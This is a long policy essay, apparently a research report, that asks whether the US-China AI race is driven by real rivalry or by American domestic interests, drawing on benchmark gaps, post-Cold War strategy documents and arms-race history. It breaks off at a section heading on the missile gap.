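# Is the US-China AI race real, or is it driven by American politics and money?

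## What does it mean to say the United States and China are in an AI race?

Nearly all of the companies that build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are American or Chinese. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. All of them train large models, which are programs that learn from huge quantities of text and other data. Training requires compute, meaning specialised chips and the processing capacity they provide. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models.

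People in Washington commonly describe AI development as a race between the two countries. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its July 2025 AI Action Plan. The year before, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans at nearly all mental work. Politicians in both parties talk this way. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a May 2025 Senate hearing at which Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that America "has to beat China in the AI race" and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China". Critics answer that American companies are mostly racing one another for money and standing, and use China as an excuse.

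The two camps often talk past each other, partly because "AI race" can mean half a dozen different things.

### What makes a competition a race

In a race, at least two parties want the same thing, each knows that the other wants it, and each tries harder because the other is trying. People often overlook the last condition. If American companies would have built the same data centers in the same year without any Chinese competitors, the two countries are not in a race, even though the United States is moving fast and China may be too.

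In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say that an actor races to AGI if its conduct in AI is "primarily driven by the goal to speed up" its own development and so get there before others. A government that wants AI mainly for hospitals and factories does not meet this definition, however much it spends. The view that a country should race also implies that it should avoid anything that would slow its own developers and try to slow the other side's, and an outsider can look for both policies. The American record on slowing China's developers is uneven. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls, the limits on selling advanced chips abroad, and now lets the chipmaker Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

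Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think a race needs a finishing line. They write that "there is no GDP race", because countries compete to grow but no level of output makes one of them the winner. The only finishing line they can find in AI is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals for good. Others doubt that AI has a finishing line. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes military AI as a steady accumulation of dangerous capabilities with no fixed endpoint. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that if American laboratories built superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), Chinese ones would probably follow closely, much as other states followed the United States in building the atomic bomb.

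Whether the word "race" fits therefore depends partly on a forecast about the technology. But two governments can race toward a finish line that does not exist, as long as both believe it does. Their speed depends on what the people in charge believe and how they act on those beliefs.

### What there is to win

AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) distinguishes three views of what winning an AI race would mean, which compete inside both the US and Chinese governments. In the first, AI is a weapon to build before the enemy does and then guard closely. In the second, AI is a commodity like oil that makes the dominant seller rich and influential. In the third, a great power enlarges its sphere of influence by giving other countries access to AI in exchange for loyalty. These views call for opposite policies, since a state that wants to guard a weapon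 restricts exports and a state that wants market share encourages them. In mid-2025, neither Washington nor Beijing had settled on one view.

The United States and China could be racing to reach AGI first, have the best current models, spread AI through their economies (diffusion), put it to military use, or sell chips and software to the rest of the world. Their standings differ by goal.

AGI is mainly an American preoccupation. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, said on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026) that the Chinese are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they take the technology very seriously and want it in factories, schools, clinics and government offices, but AGI is mostly not their overriding aim. Exceptions include DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu,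 who both talk about AGI, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

The United States is far ahead in compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. According to the Brookings commentary, however, China has a sizable advantage in robots, delivery vehicles and other hardware that runs on AI, because its manufacturers can build them cheaply and in bulk, although the American companies Waymo and Tesla are still among the world leaders in self-driving cars. Chinese models have also overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

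Military use of AI is a separate contest that does not require AGI. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, describes how American planners used an AI targeting system to select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours in February 2026.

A developer can trail in computing capacity and still gain ground in the contest for users. The Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled its model Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026, and three days later had to stop taking new subscribers because demand had outrun its computing capacity. It planned to publish the model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, within days. Anyone can download such an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that this could spread K3 far beyond the machines Moonshot controls and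 help it compete with American developers who keep their weights private.

### Four claims that the word runs together

Someone who says that America is in an AI race with China may be asserting any or all of the following:

1. The two states are rivals.
2. Both are pursuing the same goal in AI.
3. The rivalry sets the speed at which the United States develops AI.
4. The rivalry justifies that speed.

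Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. Two shipping lines that compete for the Atlantic trade are rivals, but they may have different goals, with one wanting the record for the fastest crossing and the other wanting full holds. Even if both want the record, a captain may be going at full speed only because his owners pay a bonus to whichever of their own captains docks first, which they would do even if the other line didn't exist. And if he is hurrying because he can see the other line's ship, full speed may still be unwise in fog, among icebergs.

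The fourth claim can also be true when the third is false. A company might hurry purely for the money and still happen to do what the national interest requires. An executive's greed therefore doesn't refute the case for speed, nor does an official's sincere fear of China establish it, because what causes the speed and what would justify it are separate questions that need separate evidence.

Few people dispute the first claim. Chan's account of Chinese aims casts doubt on the second. The two main explanations for the speed of American AI development conflict on the third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the fourth while granting, for the sake of argument, most of what advocates of racing believe about the power of AGI.

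### The two explanations

According to the rivalry explanation, the United States develops AI quickly because it is competing with China. The strongest version accepts that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete fiercely with one another, but holds that Washington removes obstacles for them because of China. On this view, frontier AI strengthens armies, spy agencies and industries, China is close behind, and a country that lost the lead might never recover it. American officials therefore readily approve power plants and hold back regulation, which they would not do for a technology that no rival was close to having. Ryan Hass, who directs the China center at Brookings, observed on the Brookings podcast that the Trump administration often gives the race as its reason for both policies.

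Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, belongs in this camp ("The U.S. cannot lose to China in the AI arms race"), and so does Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Outside America, Späth holds that AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for these two powers only. Burgum and Aschenbrenner are mostly making the fourth claim, that the United States should hurry. They largely take for granted the third, that it is hurrying because of China.

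The domestic explanation is that forces inside the United States drive the race. A handful of companies, backed by vast sums of investors' money, are each trying to reach AGI first, and they would move just as fast if China had no AI industry. When somebody proposes a rule that would slow them down, companies, donors and political factions cite the threat from China to protect a pace they had already chosen.

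Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI governance at the University of Cambridge, is the best-known holder of this view. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he writes that "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win", and that the existing race to AGI is mainly between American companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the practice of citing Chinese competition to argue against regulation back to at least 2018. That year Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, faced the Senate over the misuse of users' data and argued that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. His argument served Facebook's interest in avoiding regulation, but that doesn't show it was false.

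Rendall and colleagues lean toward the domestic explanation more cautiously. They think it is far from clear that the two countries are racing, and they compare the technology industry's lobbying to earlier cases of threat inflation, in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated a foreign danger. They accept that some people who talk of a race probably believe what they say.

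Many informed people hold some mixture of the two views. R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, told the Brookings podcast that in America the race looks more like "a rationalization of policy" after the fact, and does not motivate most of what the government does. Yet he thinks the race is a real political and economic imperative in China. Ó hÉigeartaigh also distrusts American rhetoric but says nearly the reverse about China, finding the stronger forms of race talk almost exclusively in the West. Chan rejected the label in June 2026, saying it "flattens everything". Five weeks later, after the launch of Kimi K3, Chan opened Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) by saying that the contest between America and China was arguably a bigger AI race than the one between OpenAI and Anthropic.

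### How far apart the models are

The rivalry explanation relies on the premise that China is close behind the United States, and there are recent measurements of the gap. Most compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. This is a reasonable but imperfect proxy for comparing the two countries, since most of China's leading models are open and most of America's are closed.

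The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) published the latest figures on December 3 in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Raschka took each open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a common scale for models of different dates, and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored as well. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score overall, 368. By this measure, China trails the United States by about three months overall but leads by about three months in models that anyone can download. Laboratories may have reached the same scores sooner with models they have not released.

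The gap looks wider in cybersecurity than in general ability, where the research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. In an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used an index of cybersecurity tests to estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the leading closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind that estimate: 160 for GLM-5.3, against 157 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March and 162 for GPT-5.5 from April. The leading closed models had by then reached 171. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, ran its own evaluations on slightly older models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through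 most of 2025.

China is between three and seven months behind the United States in published models, depending on the skill and the test, which makes it a serious competitor. The gap doesn't show whether anyone is racing, because that depends on motive. The 93-day gap between Moonshot and Anthropic would look the same whether Moonshot was straining to overtake or content to stay at a distance that costs little to maintain. Following is cheaper than leading when the leader's knowledge spreads to others. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to the Brookings commentary, this explains only part of their performance, since the Chinese laboratories also publish innovations of their own.

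The number also grows as time passes. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the other 29 days passed before Raschka calculated the gap. A gap of this size can exist within one country. Raschka calculates that when Meta, a Californian company, released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, the model was 71 days behind the best closed models.

Evidence of a race would have to show one side responding to the other. For example, an American company might raise its spending because of a Chinese release, or Washington might not pass a rule that it would have passed if Beijing were not building AI.

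## Why did American strategy after the Cold War come to require a technological lead?

American officials decided that the United States had to stay ahead in technology before they settled on China as the main rival. The decision goes back to 1991, when the Soviet Union was collapsing and Pentagon planners had to find a new purpose for the American military. They chose primacy, which meant keeping the United States so far ahead that no other power could rival it. Over the next three decades, their successors extended this goal from weapons to chips and AI, and came to measure the American lead mainly against China.

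### A lead over nobody in particular

The historian Hal Brands (2018), in *Choosing Primacy*, describes a wide public debate as the Cold War ended over whether America should seek primacy. Jeane Kirkpatrick, who had been Ronald Reagan's ambassador to the United Nations, wanted America to become "a normal country in a normal time". Harold Brown, a former secretary of defense, thought military spending could fall by as much as half if the Soviet threat kept fading. But President George H. W. Bush and his advisers believed that American power had kept Europe and East Asia stable since 1945, and that old rivalries might return without it. The Gulf War of 1991 strengthened their view. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait showed that new threats could appear without warning, and American forces then routed Iraq's army with advanced weapons built for a war against the Soviet Union.

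In February 1992, Pentagon officials circulated a draft of the Defense Planning Guidance, a classified document that tells the armed services what to prepare for. Zalmay Khalilzad, an aide to the undersecretary for policy, Paul Wolfowitz, led the drafting. The New York Times published leaked excerpts on March 8. The first objective, as reprinted in MERIP's *One World, No Rivals* (1992), was to "prevent the reemergence of a new rival" on the scale of the Soviet Union, and it did not single out China. The United States was therefore to stop any hostile power from dominating Western Europe, East Asia, the former Soviet Union or Southwest Asia, because the resources of such a region could make whoever controlled them a global power. The draft also called for discouraging rich allies from seeking a larger role, partly by looking after their interests and partly by keeping a military that nobody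 could hope to match. Critics noticed that this seemed to apply to Germany, Japan and India as well as to enemies.

The United States needed a technological lead to keep its military primacy on a smaller peacetime budget. Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense, did not think military spending could stay at Cold War levels. In late 1989, when the yearly military budget was about $300 billion, he conceded that the administration might have to cut as much as $180 billion over six years. With better weapons, a smaller force could still be stronger than any other country's. As early as September 1991, the Pentagon official Abram Shulsky wrote that the United States should stay a "generation ahead" in weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *Prevent the Reemergence of a New Rival* (2008), a collection of the declassified drafts.

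Democrats attacked the draft. Senator Joe Biden called it a "Pax Americana", and George Stephanopoulos, then working on Bill Clinton's presidential campaign, called it "an excuse for big budgets". Cheney's aides softened the language, replacing "rival" with "hostile power", but the version the Pentagon published in January 1993 kept the aim to "dominate the military-technological revolution". Clinton then followed much the same strategy on a somewhat smaller budget, and the United States still accounted for 35 to 40 percent of the world's military spending. Brands sees this continuity as evidence that primacy was a mainstream view in both parties.

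### Why ordinary growth can count as a threat

A country that only wants to be safe can stop arming once it can repel an attack, but one that wants no rival must also consider how far behind other countries are. If the second-largest economy doubles while the largest grows by a quarter, the leader's margin shrinks. This is true even if the smaller country has threatened nobody and spent its new wealth on railways, because it can now afford many more ships, engineers and laboratories.

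Military planners also tend to judge another state by what it could do rather than what it wants, since intentions can change faster than arsenals. Robert Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, told a think-tank audience that the Pentagon builds its program around "potential adversary capabilities, not necessarily intentions". Work borrowed the political scientist John Mearsheimer's definition of a great power as a state that could put up a serious fight against the United States in an all-out conventional war and whose nuclear weapons would survive a first strike. By that standard, a country can become a competitor of the United States just by becoming able to defend itself against it.

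The political scientist Joshua Shifrinson (2020), in *Neo-Primacy and the Pitfalls of US Strategy*, argues that Washington's "competition" strategy toward China is really a revived form of primacy, which he calls "neo-primacy". If he is right, some competition follows whenever a large country outside the American alliance system gets richer.

American officials have never treated every country's growth alike. The 1992 draft Defense Planning Guidance warned of hostile powers and sought to keep the rich democracies content under American protection. Japan and Germany stayed allies. China is a one-party state with its own territorial claims and no alliance with Washington, so American planners viewed its growth differently.

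### From better weapons to commercial AI

By 2014 America's military lead was shrinking. In *"Defense Innovation Days" Opening Keynote*, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel (2014) told defense contractors that China and Russia were trying to close the technology gap. Both were developing weapons that seemed designed to stop the United States from moving ships, aircraft and troops into a distant region. Hagel had asked Work, his deputy, to develop a third "offset strategy".

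An offset uses technology to make up for an opponent's advantage in numbers or geography. In the 1950s the United States deployed battlefield nuclear weapons because it could not match the size of the Soviet army. By the 1970s the Soviets had caught up in nuclear weapons, so the American threat to use them was no longer believable. The Pentagon turned instead to missiles and bombs that could steer themselves to a target. Forty years later other countries had guided weapons too.

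Hagel mentioned robotics and advanced computing but not AI. Fifteen months later, Work put AI and autonomy at the center of the plan. He described learning machines that would spot the early signs of an attack in masses of data, or respond to missiles and cyberattacks faster than any person could. Other systems would help commanders make decisions, or let one person direct a swarm of drones. He expected the 2017 budget to include $12 billion to $15 billion for war games, experiments and demonstrations.

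This plan had a weakness that the earlier offsets lacked. In the 1970s, Work said, American planners knew that the Soviets could not follow them into advanced information technology. But advances in AI were "driven by the commercial world and not government", so they would be available to everybody. Work warned against counting on a lasting advantage. He accepted that there would be "fast followers" as long as the United States was a "fast leader". The strategy of primacy begins to look like a race here, because a country whose rivals can catch up this quickly has to keep advancing to stay ahead.

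The argument for a commercial lead starts with the United States' reliance on better weapons to win with fewer troops. Those weapons increasingly depend on chips and AI, and private companies develop most of that technology. If Chinese companies catch up with American ones, the Chinese military may catch up as well. By this reasoning, national security requires American companies to stay ahead.

The last step is less secure than the others. Work compared the situation to the years between the world wars, when every major army could get radios, aircraft and engines, and the Germans gained an advantage by combining them into blitzkrieg. If the analogy holds, a military that adopts AI well could beat one whose country invented it, and a few months' lead in commercial models might matter little.

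The first Trump administration built the commercial argument into national policy. The White House's *National Security Strategy* (2017) said that "great power competition returned" after years of American complacency. It called for "overmatch", meaning forces so superior that Americans would never face a fair fight, and listed AI among the technologies to prioritize. It also grouped universities, national laboratories and private companies into a "National Security Innovation Base". Once officials count a software company or a chemistry department as part of the country's defenses, they can treat foreign investment and student visas as security questions, and the strategy included plans to tighten the rules on both.

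A month later the Pentagon put competition between states ahead of terrorism as its main concern. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018) warns, much as Work did, that competitors will also have new technology because it comes from the commercial sector, and that this "risks eroding the conventional overmatch" Americans were used to. The proposed remedy included changes to "industry culture" and "investment sources", which are unusual subjects for a defense strategy.

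### Who sat on the 2021 commission

In a 2018 defense bill, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise it on AI. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021). In a 756-page report delivered in March 2021, the commissioners called for billions of dollars in public spending and wrote that "we must win the AI competition". They described China as an AI peer in some areas.

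The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report* lists fifteen members. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, by then out of the Pentagon, was vice chair. Four more worked for large companies that sell cloud computing:

- Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle
- Andrew Jassy, who was about to become chief executive of Amazon
- Eric Horvitz, chief scientist of Microsoft
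- Andrew Moore, head of AI at Google Cloud

The other nine were Steve Chien, Mignon Clyburn, Chris Darby, Kenneth Ford, José-Marie Griffiths, Gilman Louie, William Mark, Jason Matheny and Katharina McFarland. They included scientists, investors and former officials.

VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* says that Horvitz and Moore abstained from voting on two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest. But the companies' interest went beyond those chapters. Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all stood to gain from a government that bought more AI and saw the technology as a contest with China. This is a good reason to check the commissioners' claims, although Congress would have had trouble finding fifteen AI experts with no stake in the technology. Their view of China as a serious competitor has held up well, since the best Chinese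 models are now only months behind the American ones. It's harder to check whether the United States had to win, as they claimed, or to say what winning would mean. They wrote of a "race for AI supremacy" but also warned that it was unlike the race to the moon, which had an obvious finishing line.

A small group carried these ideas from one institution to the next. Work, for example, helped design the third offset, then helped lead the commission, and later joined the board of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group that Schmidt set up to continue the commission's work. The project's *Platforms Panel Interim Panel Report* (2023) lists the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz and LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman among the advisers to one of its panels.

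### "As large of a lead as possible"

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced a change of doctrine at that group's summit on September 16, 2022. The United States had used export controls on a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of competitors in certain key technologies. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said that this approach no longer suited the times and that America now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

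Under the old rule, once a rival was two generations behind, American companies could sell it older products and Washington didn't need a larger lead. Under the new rule, no lead is big enough, and holding the rival back is as useful as moving forward because either one widens the gap. Three weeks later, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China.

Sullivan gave two main reasons. First, advanced chips are "foundational", meaning that many other technologies depend on them, so a lead in chips spreads to those technologies. Second, sanctions on Russia after it invaded Ukraine had shown that export controls could weaken an opponent's army as well as protect American secrets. He said Russia was reduced to putting dishwasher chips in military equipment. He also spoke of a competitor "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership", plainly China, but did not point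 to any specific recent action by China. He called leadership in computing, including AI, a national security imperative, but demanded the largest possible lead only in certain foundational technologies, with chips as his example.

President Trump dropped that limit when he called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" in a foreword to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Mary Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, summarizes the plan's three parts as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Pentagon officials in 1992 had wanted better technology in order to keep military supremacy, but by 2025 the president was treating technological supremacy as a goal of its own.

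Governments don't always follow their strategy documents. The administration that published the Action Plan later allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with the goal of unchallenged dominance and even harder to reconcile with Sullivan's rule. Even when a president demands a technological lead, companies may be building one for other reasons.

### Did primacy need an opponent?

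Advocates of restraint want the United States to keep fewer military commitments abroad and to live with other great powers instead of outmatching them all. Some of them think Washington turned to China because it needed a new opponent. Van Jackson, who teaches international relations in New Zealand, and Michael Brenes, a historian at Yale, make this case in their book *The Rivalry Peril*. According to *Book Talk* from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that also argues for restraint, the foreign policy establishment had lost credibility through failed wars and financial turmoil, and "competition" with China gave it a unifying purpose again.

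Jackson and Brenes also see rivalry as a domestic political project. Kaiser Kuo (2026), who interviewed them for the podcast *Sinica*, summarizes their argument that rivalry changes budgets, norms and political coalitions in ways that harm American democracy. According to a review in Responsible Statecraft, they think a flattering memory of the Cold War helps that project. Americans remember beating the Soviet Union while becoming stronger and more united, but forget the damage at home and in the countries where the superpowers fought through proxies.

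An anecdote from 1992 fits their theory. In The National Interest's *Was the Iraq War Conceived in a Secret 1992 Document?*, Khalilzad recalls that Cheney read the draft guidance overnight and told him, "You've discovered a new rationale for our role in the world." Cheney apparently wanted to keep the role and was glad to have found a reason for it. His remark could also be read more charitably. When a country loses the threat it has organized its defenses around for forty years, somebody has to explain what the remaining forces are for, and an honest explanation would also be a new rationale.

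Defenders of primacy reply that the policy worked and that China's own behavior changed American minds. Brands points out that no coalition formed against the United States in the quarter-century after the Cold War, and that most major industrial countries preferred to stay aligned with it. Even Mearsheimer, a persistent critic of American strategy, accepts that the American presence in Europe and East Asia helped prevent major wars. Brands concedes that primacy was expensive and tempted American leaders to overuse their power. American officials in 2017 could cite China's military buildup, its theft of American trade secrets and its pressure on its neighbors.

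The order of events partly supports both sides. The goal of having no rival and the demand for weapons a generation ahead came more than twenty years before China started building artificial islands in the South China Sea in December 2013, so Chinese conduct in the 2010s cannot have caused either. American military interest in AI also predates China's national AI plan. Work gave his speech nineteen months before Beijing published that plan in July 2017, although he said China was already investing heavily in robotics and autonomy.

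The decision to treat China as the main competitor came later, and it followed real changes. Work dated the end of America's unchallenged period to China's island-building and Russia's seizure of Crimea in March 2014. Hagel announced the third offset six months after the seizure, and the strategies that put great-power competition first came out in 2017 and 2018. This timing fits poorly with the theory that Washington needed an enemy. So does the fact that American governments had supported China's rise for decades in the hope that it would become more liberal. Jackson and Brenes could answer that terrorism served as the enemy after 2001, and that the Pentagon moved on to China just as the Islamic State was losing its territory. But the theory doesn't explain why China built its missiles and island bases.

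The demand for a lead probably came from American strategy, and China's growth and conduct made China the country it applied to. Sullivan's change in 2022 is harder to attribute to either. It followed years of Chinese military growth, but his stated reasons had as much to do with the nature of chips and the war in Ukraine as with China.

The two countries may be caught in a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which then arms in response, so we can't tell from the dates alone who provoked whom. In March 1992 some analysts warned that the tone of the leaked draft might encourage other powers to buy advanced weapons and catch up. Four years later China fired missiles near Taiwan to intimidate the island, and Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. His defense secretary, William Perry, said the fleet would remind Beijing that the United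 States was the premier military power in the western Pacific. The Chinese weapons that worried Hagel in 2014 were the kind that keep such carriers away. American planners could see them as an attempt to push the United States out of Asia even if Chinese planners called them defensive.

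## What did earlier arms races owe to foreign threats and to interests at home?

Historians of earlier arms races have also struggled to tell who provoked whom. When two countries build weapons and each cites the other as the reason, part of the build-up may be a response to the rival. Part of it might have happened anyway, because an air force, a shipyard or a politician at home wanted it. A simple equation shows why these two parts are hard to separate and what evidence would separate them.

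### One equation and two explanations

Lewis Fry Richardson was a Quaker physicist who worked on the mathematics of weather. While serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War, he began to write the causes of war as equations. His best-known model describes how fast a country adds to its arms:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

Here x is the country's own level of arms, y is its rival's, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The number k measures how strongly the country responds to its rival's arms, and a measures how much cost holds back its arming, an effect that grows as the country arms more. The last term, g, is a constant push to arm that doesn't depend on what the rival has. Pressure from interests at home belongs in g, which Richardson called "grievance", but so does hostility toward the rival that would persist even if the rival had no weapons.

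Suppose that a is 1 and the rival's level, y, is 2. A reactive country has k = 0.5 and g = 1, so it stops adding arms when 0.5 × 2 − x + 1 = 0, or x = 2. An inward-looking country ignores its rival (k = 0) but faces twice the pressure at home (g = 2), so it stops when 2 − x = 0, which is also x = 2. Both have the same number of weapons, so we can tell them apart only when y changes. If the rival disarms and y drops to 0, the reactive country falls to 1 and the inward-looking one stays at 2.

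The rival has its own equation, dy/dt = lx − by + h, where l is its response, b its costs and h its constant push. If these values match the reactive country's, both countries settle at 2. If the two responses are strong enough that kl exceeds ab, they never settle, and each addition provokes a larger one.

Richardson tested the model on the military spending of the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914. Spending grew exponentially, as the model predicts for a runaway race, and Richardson took this as support. But *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, by the economist Ron Smith (2020), points out that spending can also grow exponentially for purely internal reasons, such as a powerful arms industry, or because both countries are responding to a third. Later researchers estimated k directly from decades of budgets and found little evidence of stable reactions. India and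 Pakistan looked like an exception from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both went nuclear. If American and Chinese AI spending rise together, that is therefore only weak evidence that the two countries are reacting to each other.

Governments also respond to what they believe y is, and they may be wrong. Suppose the reactive country's rival has no arms, but officials think its level is 2. The country arms up to 2, twice what it would choose if it knew the truth. Threat inflation raises the believed value of y. The people who accept the exaggeration are reacting to a foreign rival, but if somebody exaggerated in order to get the weapons, the cause is domestic.

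### How a coalition oversells a threat

In *Myths of Empire*, the political scientist Jack Snyder compares early twentieth-century Germany, interwar Japan, Victorian Britain, the Soviet Union after 1945 and the United States in the Cold War to explain why great powers so often harm themselves with aggressive foreign policies. Snyder argues that groups with narrow interests, such as a bigger navy, a colony or protection from imports, form a coalition by backing each other's demands. The resulting package is expensive and would be hard to sell as a set of favors, so the groups defend it as necessary for the nation's survival. The politicians who hold the coalition together repeat the argument.

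Imperial Germany is the classic example of domestic interests helping to drive an arms race. Heavy industry wanted battleships, the great landowners wanted tariffs on foreign grain, and politicians brought the two groups together behind a program they presented as essential to German security.

Over time, many of the people who make such arguments come to believe them, and so does the public. So if Snyder is right, an official's sincere fear doesn't show that the fear began with the foreign threat.

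Snyder also describes the forms these arguments take, one of which is a chain of disasters that begins with a small loss. In 1898 British leaders worried that a few French explorers at Fashoda, on the upper Nile, might dam the river. They feared this would ruin Egypt and set off a revolt, and that Britain would then lose the Suez Canal, India, and finally its whole economy. Each step in this argument was weak, but Britain and France came close to war. Arguments that a few months' lead in AI will end in permanent domination have a similar structure. They may still be right, but each step needs its own evidence.

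Another form treats the enemy as relentless but assumes it won't respond to a buildup. German naval strategists before 1914 said that Britain would use its fleet to cut off German trade, but would not seriously resist when Germany built a fleet to match. An American makes the same mistake by thinking that China will do anything to win in AI but won't speed up when the United States does.

Snyder's book is about imperial overreach rather than fast technological development, but Rendall and colleagues cite it when they criticize the technology industry's lobbying. Its most useful point for AI may be that countries differ in how well they learn. Germany and Japan continued their aggression even after it had made them less safe, while the Soviet Union and the United States were better at changing course. A country responding to a real danger should change its policy when the danger turns out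 to be smaller than it had seemed.

### Weapons that came before their justification

Matthew Evangelista found in *Innovation and the Arms Race* that ideas for new nuclear weapons in the United States came "from the bottom", from military officials and from researchers in companies and government laboratories. In the Soviet Union they came from the top, usually in response to something the Americans had done, which made the Soviet Union the more reactive of the two.

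In his earlier thesis, *Technological innovation and the arms race*, Evangelista argues that American scientists and officers promote a weapon until it has strong support in the bureaucracy, and that a foreign threat becomes the justification only then. His main case is the battlefield nuclear weapons of the 1950s. Pentagon officials later described these as an answer to the size of the Soviet army, but in his account the push for them began with people who had a promising technology and wanted to develop it.

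The Soviet threat could still be a good reason to build the weapons even if it was cited only after they were designed, since the Soviet army really was larger. Congress might also have refused to pay for them without a Soviet Union, in which case the threat determined how many the United States built even though it didn't inspire the design. Applying Evangelista's finding to AI means asking separately who wanted the technology first and who removed the obstacles to it, and why.

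Other writers on American weapons disagree about how much domestic pressures are to blame. Sapolsky and Gholz (2021), in *The defense innovation machine*, attribute heavy American spending on military research partly to rivalry within the defense system and partly to unusual political concern about casualties. They consider common warnings that China is overtaking the United States too alarmist. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter, however, argued in the 1970s that the United States had not driven the race with the Soviet Union, and Trachtenberg (2020), in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, endorses that work. Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, also cites Colin Gray's view that every country arms for its own mixture of reasons.

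### The German bomb that wasn't coming

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began as a response to Germany. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and refugees from the Nazis feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. In August 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilárd wrote to President Roosevelt urging action. Roosevelt approved an atomic program in October 1941, and at its peak it took 0.4% of American GDP.

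Germany dropped out of the race for an atomic bomb early. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), Hitler decided against an all-out effort in June 1942. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and German factories needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The first nuclear chain reaction took place in Chicago six months later.

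The Americans didn't know this, so they believed y was far higher than it was and reacted sensibly to that belief. The Bulletin article accepts that the scientists were right to press ahead in 1942, given the information they had. But by the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany had abandoned its project, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos because his reason for being there was gone. Few colleagues followed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States used the bomb on Japan in August.

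This looks like the inward-looking country, which carries on after y falls to zero. But the United States was still fighting Japan, which gave it another foreign reason to finish the bomb, although Japan had no serious atomic program either. The project also had momentum by then, with its staff and factories in place and the weapon nearly ready. Fear of a German bomb is a much better explanation for why the project started than for why it continued.

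The rush to build the atomic bomb had harmful effects. The essay *Are you really in a race?* estimates that the Manhattan Project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade. Soviet spies stole the project's secrets, which helped the Soviet Union test a bomb in 1949, only four years after the Americans.

### The missile gap and who gained from it

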